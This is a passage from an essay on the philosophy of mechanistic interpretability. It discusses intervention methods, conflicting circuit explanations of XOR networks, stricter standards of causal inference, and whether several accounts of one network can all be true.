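Accounts that seem to conflict may explain different things. In another experiment, Yavuz had a language model choose between two capital cities, such as Paris and Stockholm. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because these neurons were about equally active on every question. They help explain the strength of the preference, but not why the model chose Paris rather than Stockholm.

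Differences like this may account for part of Mahale's result. Some settings measured only the model's preference for one name over the other, while others measured changes across all the words it might produce, so the foils were different. Using the same measure throughout reduced disagreement more than fixing any other setting did, but the statements still differed 59% of the time.

The broader pluralism that Williams and colleagues defend does not resolve the original difficulty when the contrast is fixed. Méloux and colleagues asked one question about each network and still found many answers. Any of them may be enough for someone who wants to control the network, but someone who wants to know how it computes XOR still has to ask whether they are all true.

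### A stricter logic of inference

Hu and colleagues think researchers often claim more than their experiments establish. Their principles separate claims that are easy to confuse. A network may contain information without using it, and a part may affect the output without anyone knowing what it contributes. Researchers may also know what each part contributes but not how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues add that every result depends on how researchers measured it, and that the choice to study neurons, features or circuits is itself a hypothesis. Franklin-Hall's complaint that mechanists have no standard for choosing parts applies here too, but treating the choice as a hypothesis at least lets researchers reject bad choices.

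An experiment on mice illustrates the approach. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons on both sides of a region at the front of its brain become active. Each side might maintain this activity independently, the two might back each other up, or each might need the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover before the movement was due. This supported the second possibility, that either side can maintain the plan and restore the other. Showing only that the region matters could not have distinguished these possibilities.

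The same approach could narrow down the explanations of XOR. The interchange test compares only final outputs, so two algorithms might pass it even if they specify different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues required their circuit interpretations to fit every neuron in the circuit, but they checked this without intervening on those neurons. Because they applied the two tests separately, we can't tell from their totals how many explanations would pass both. They also note that full causal abstraction is stricter than the interchange test, since it requires an account to cover all of the network's states.

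Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same when the network or the method changes. For instance, sparse autoencoders trained separately on one model can find different features, while the larger patterns of activity that contain those features recur. The features may then be alternative descriptions of one structure, as an ontic theorist would expect. But a stable result can still be wrong, because several methods can share the same mistaken assumption.

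More than one account may still pass stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations give identical predictions. For a small network, researchers could in principle try every intervention. If two accounts agreed about the result of each one, then on Woodward's view of causation they would agree about everything that makes a difference. They might still list different relevant factors, because one could describe single neurons and the other weighted sums of them. An ontic theorist can say that both lists describe the same dependences. But if people then choose the list that is easier to follow, the parts included in the explanation depend partly on their interests.
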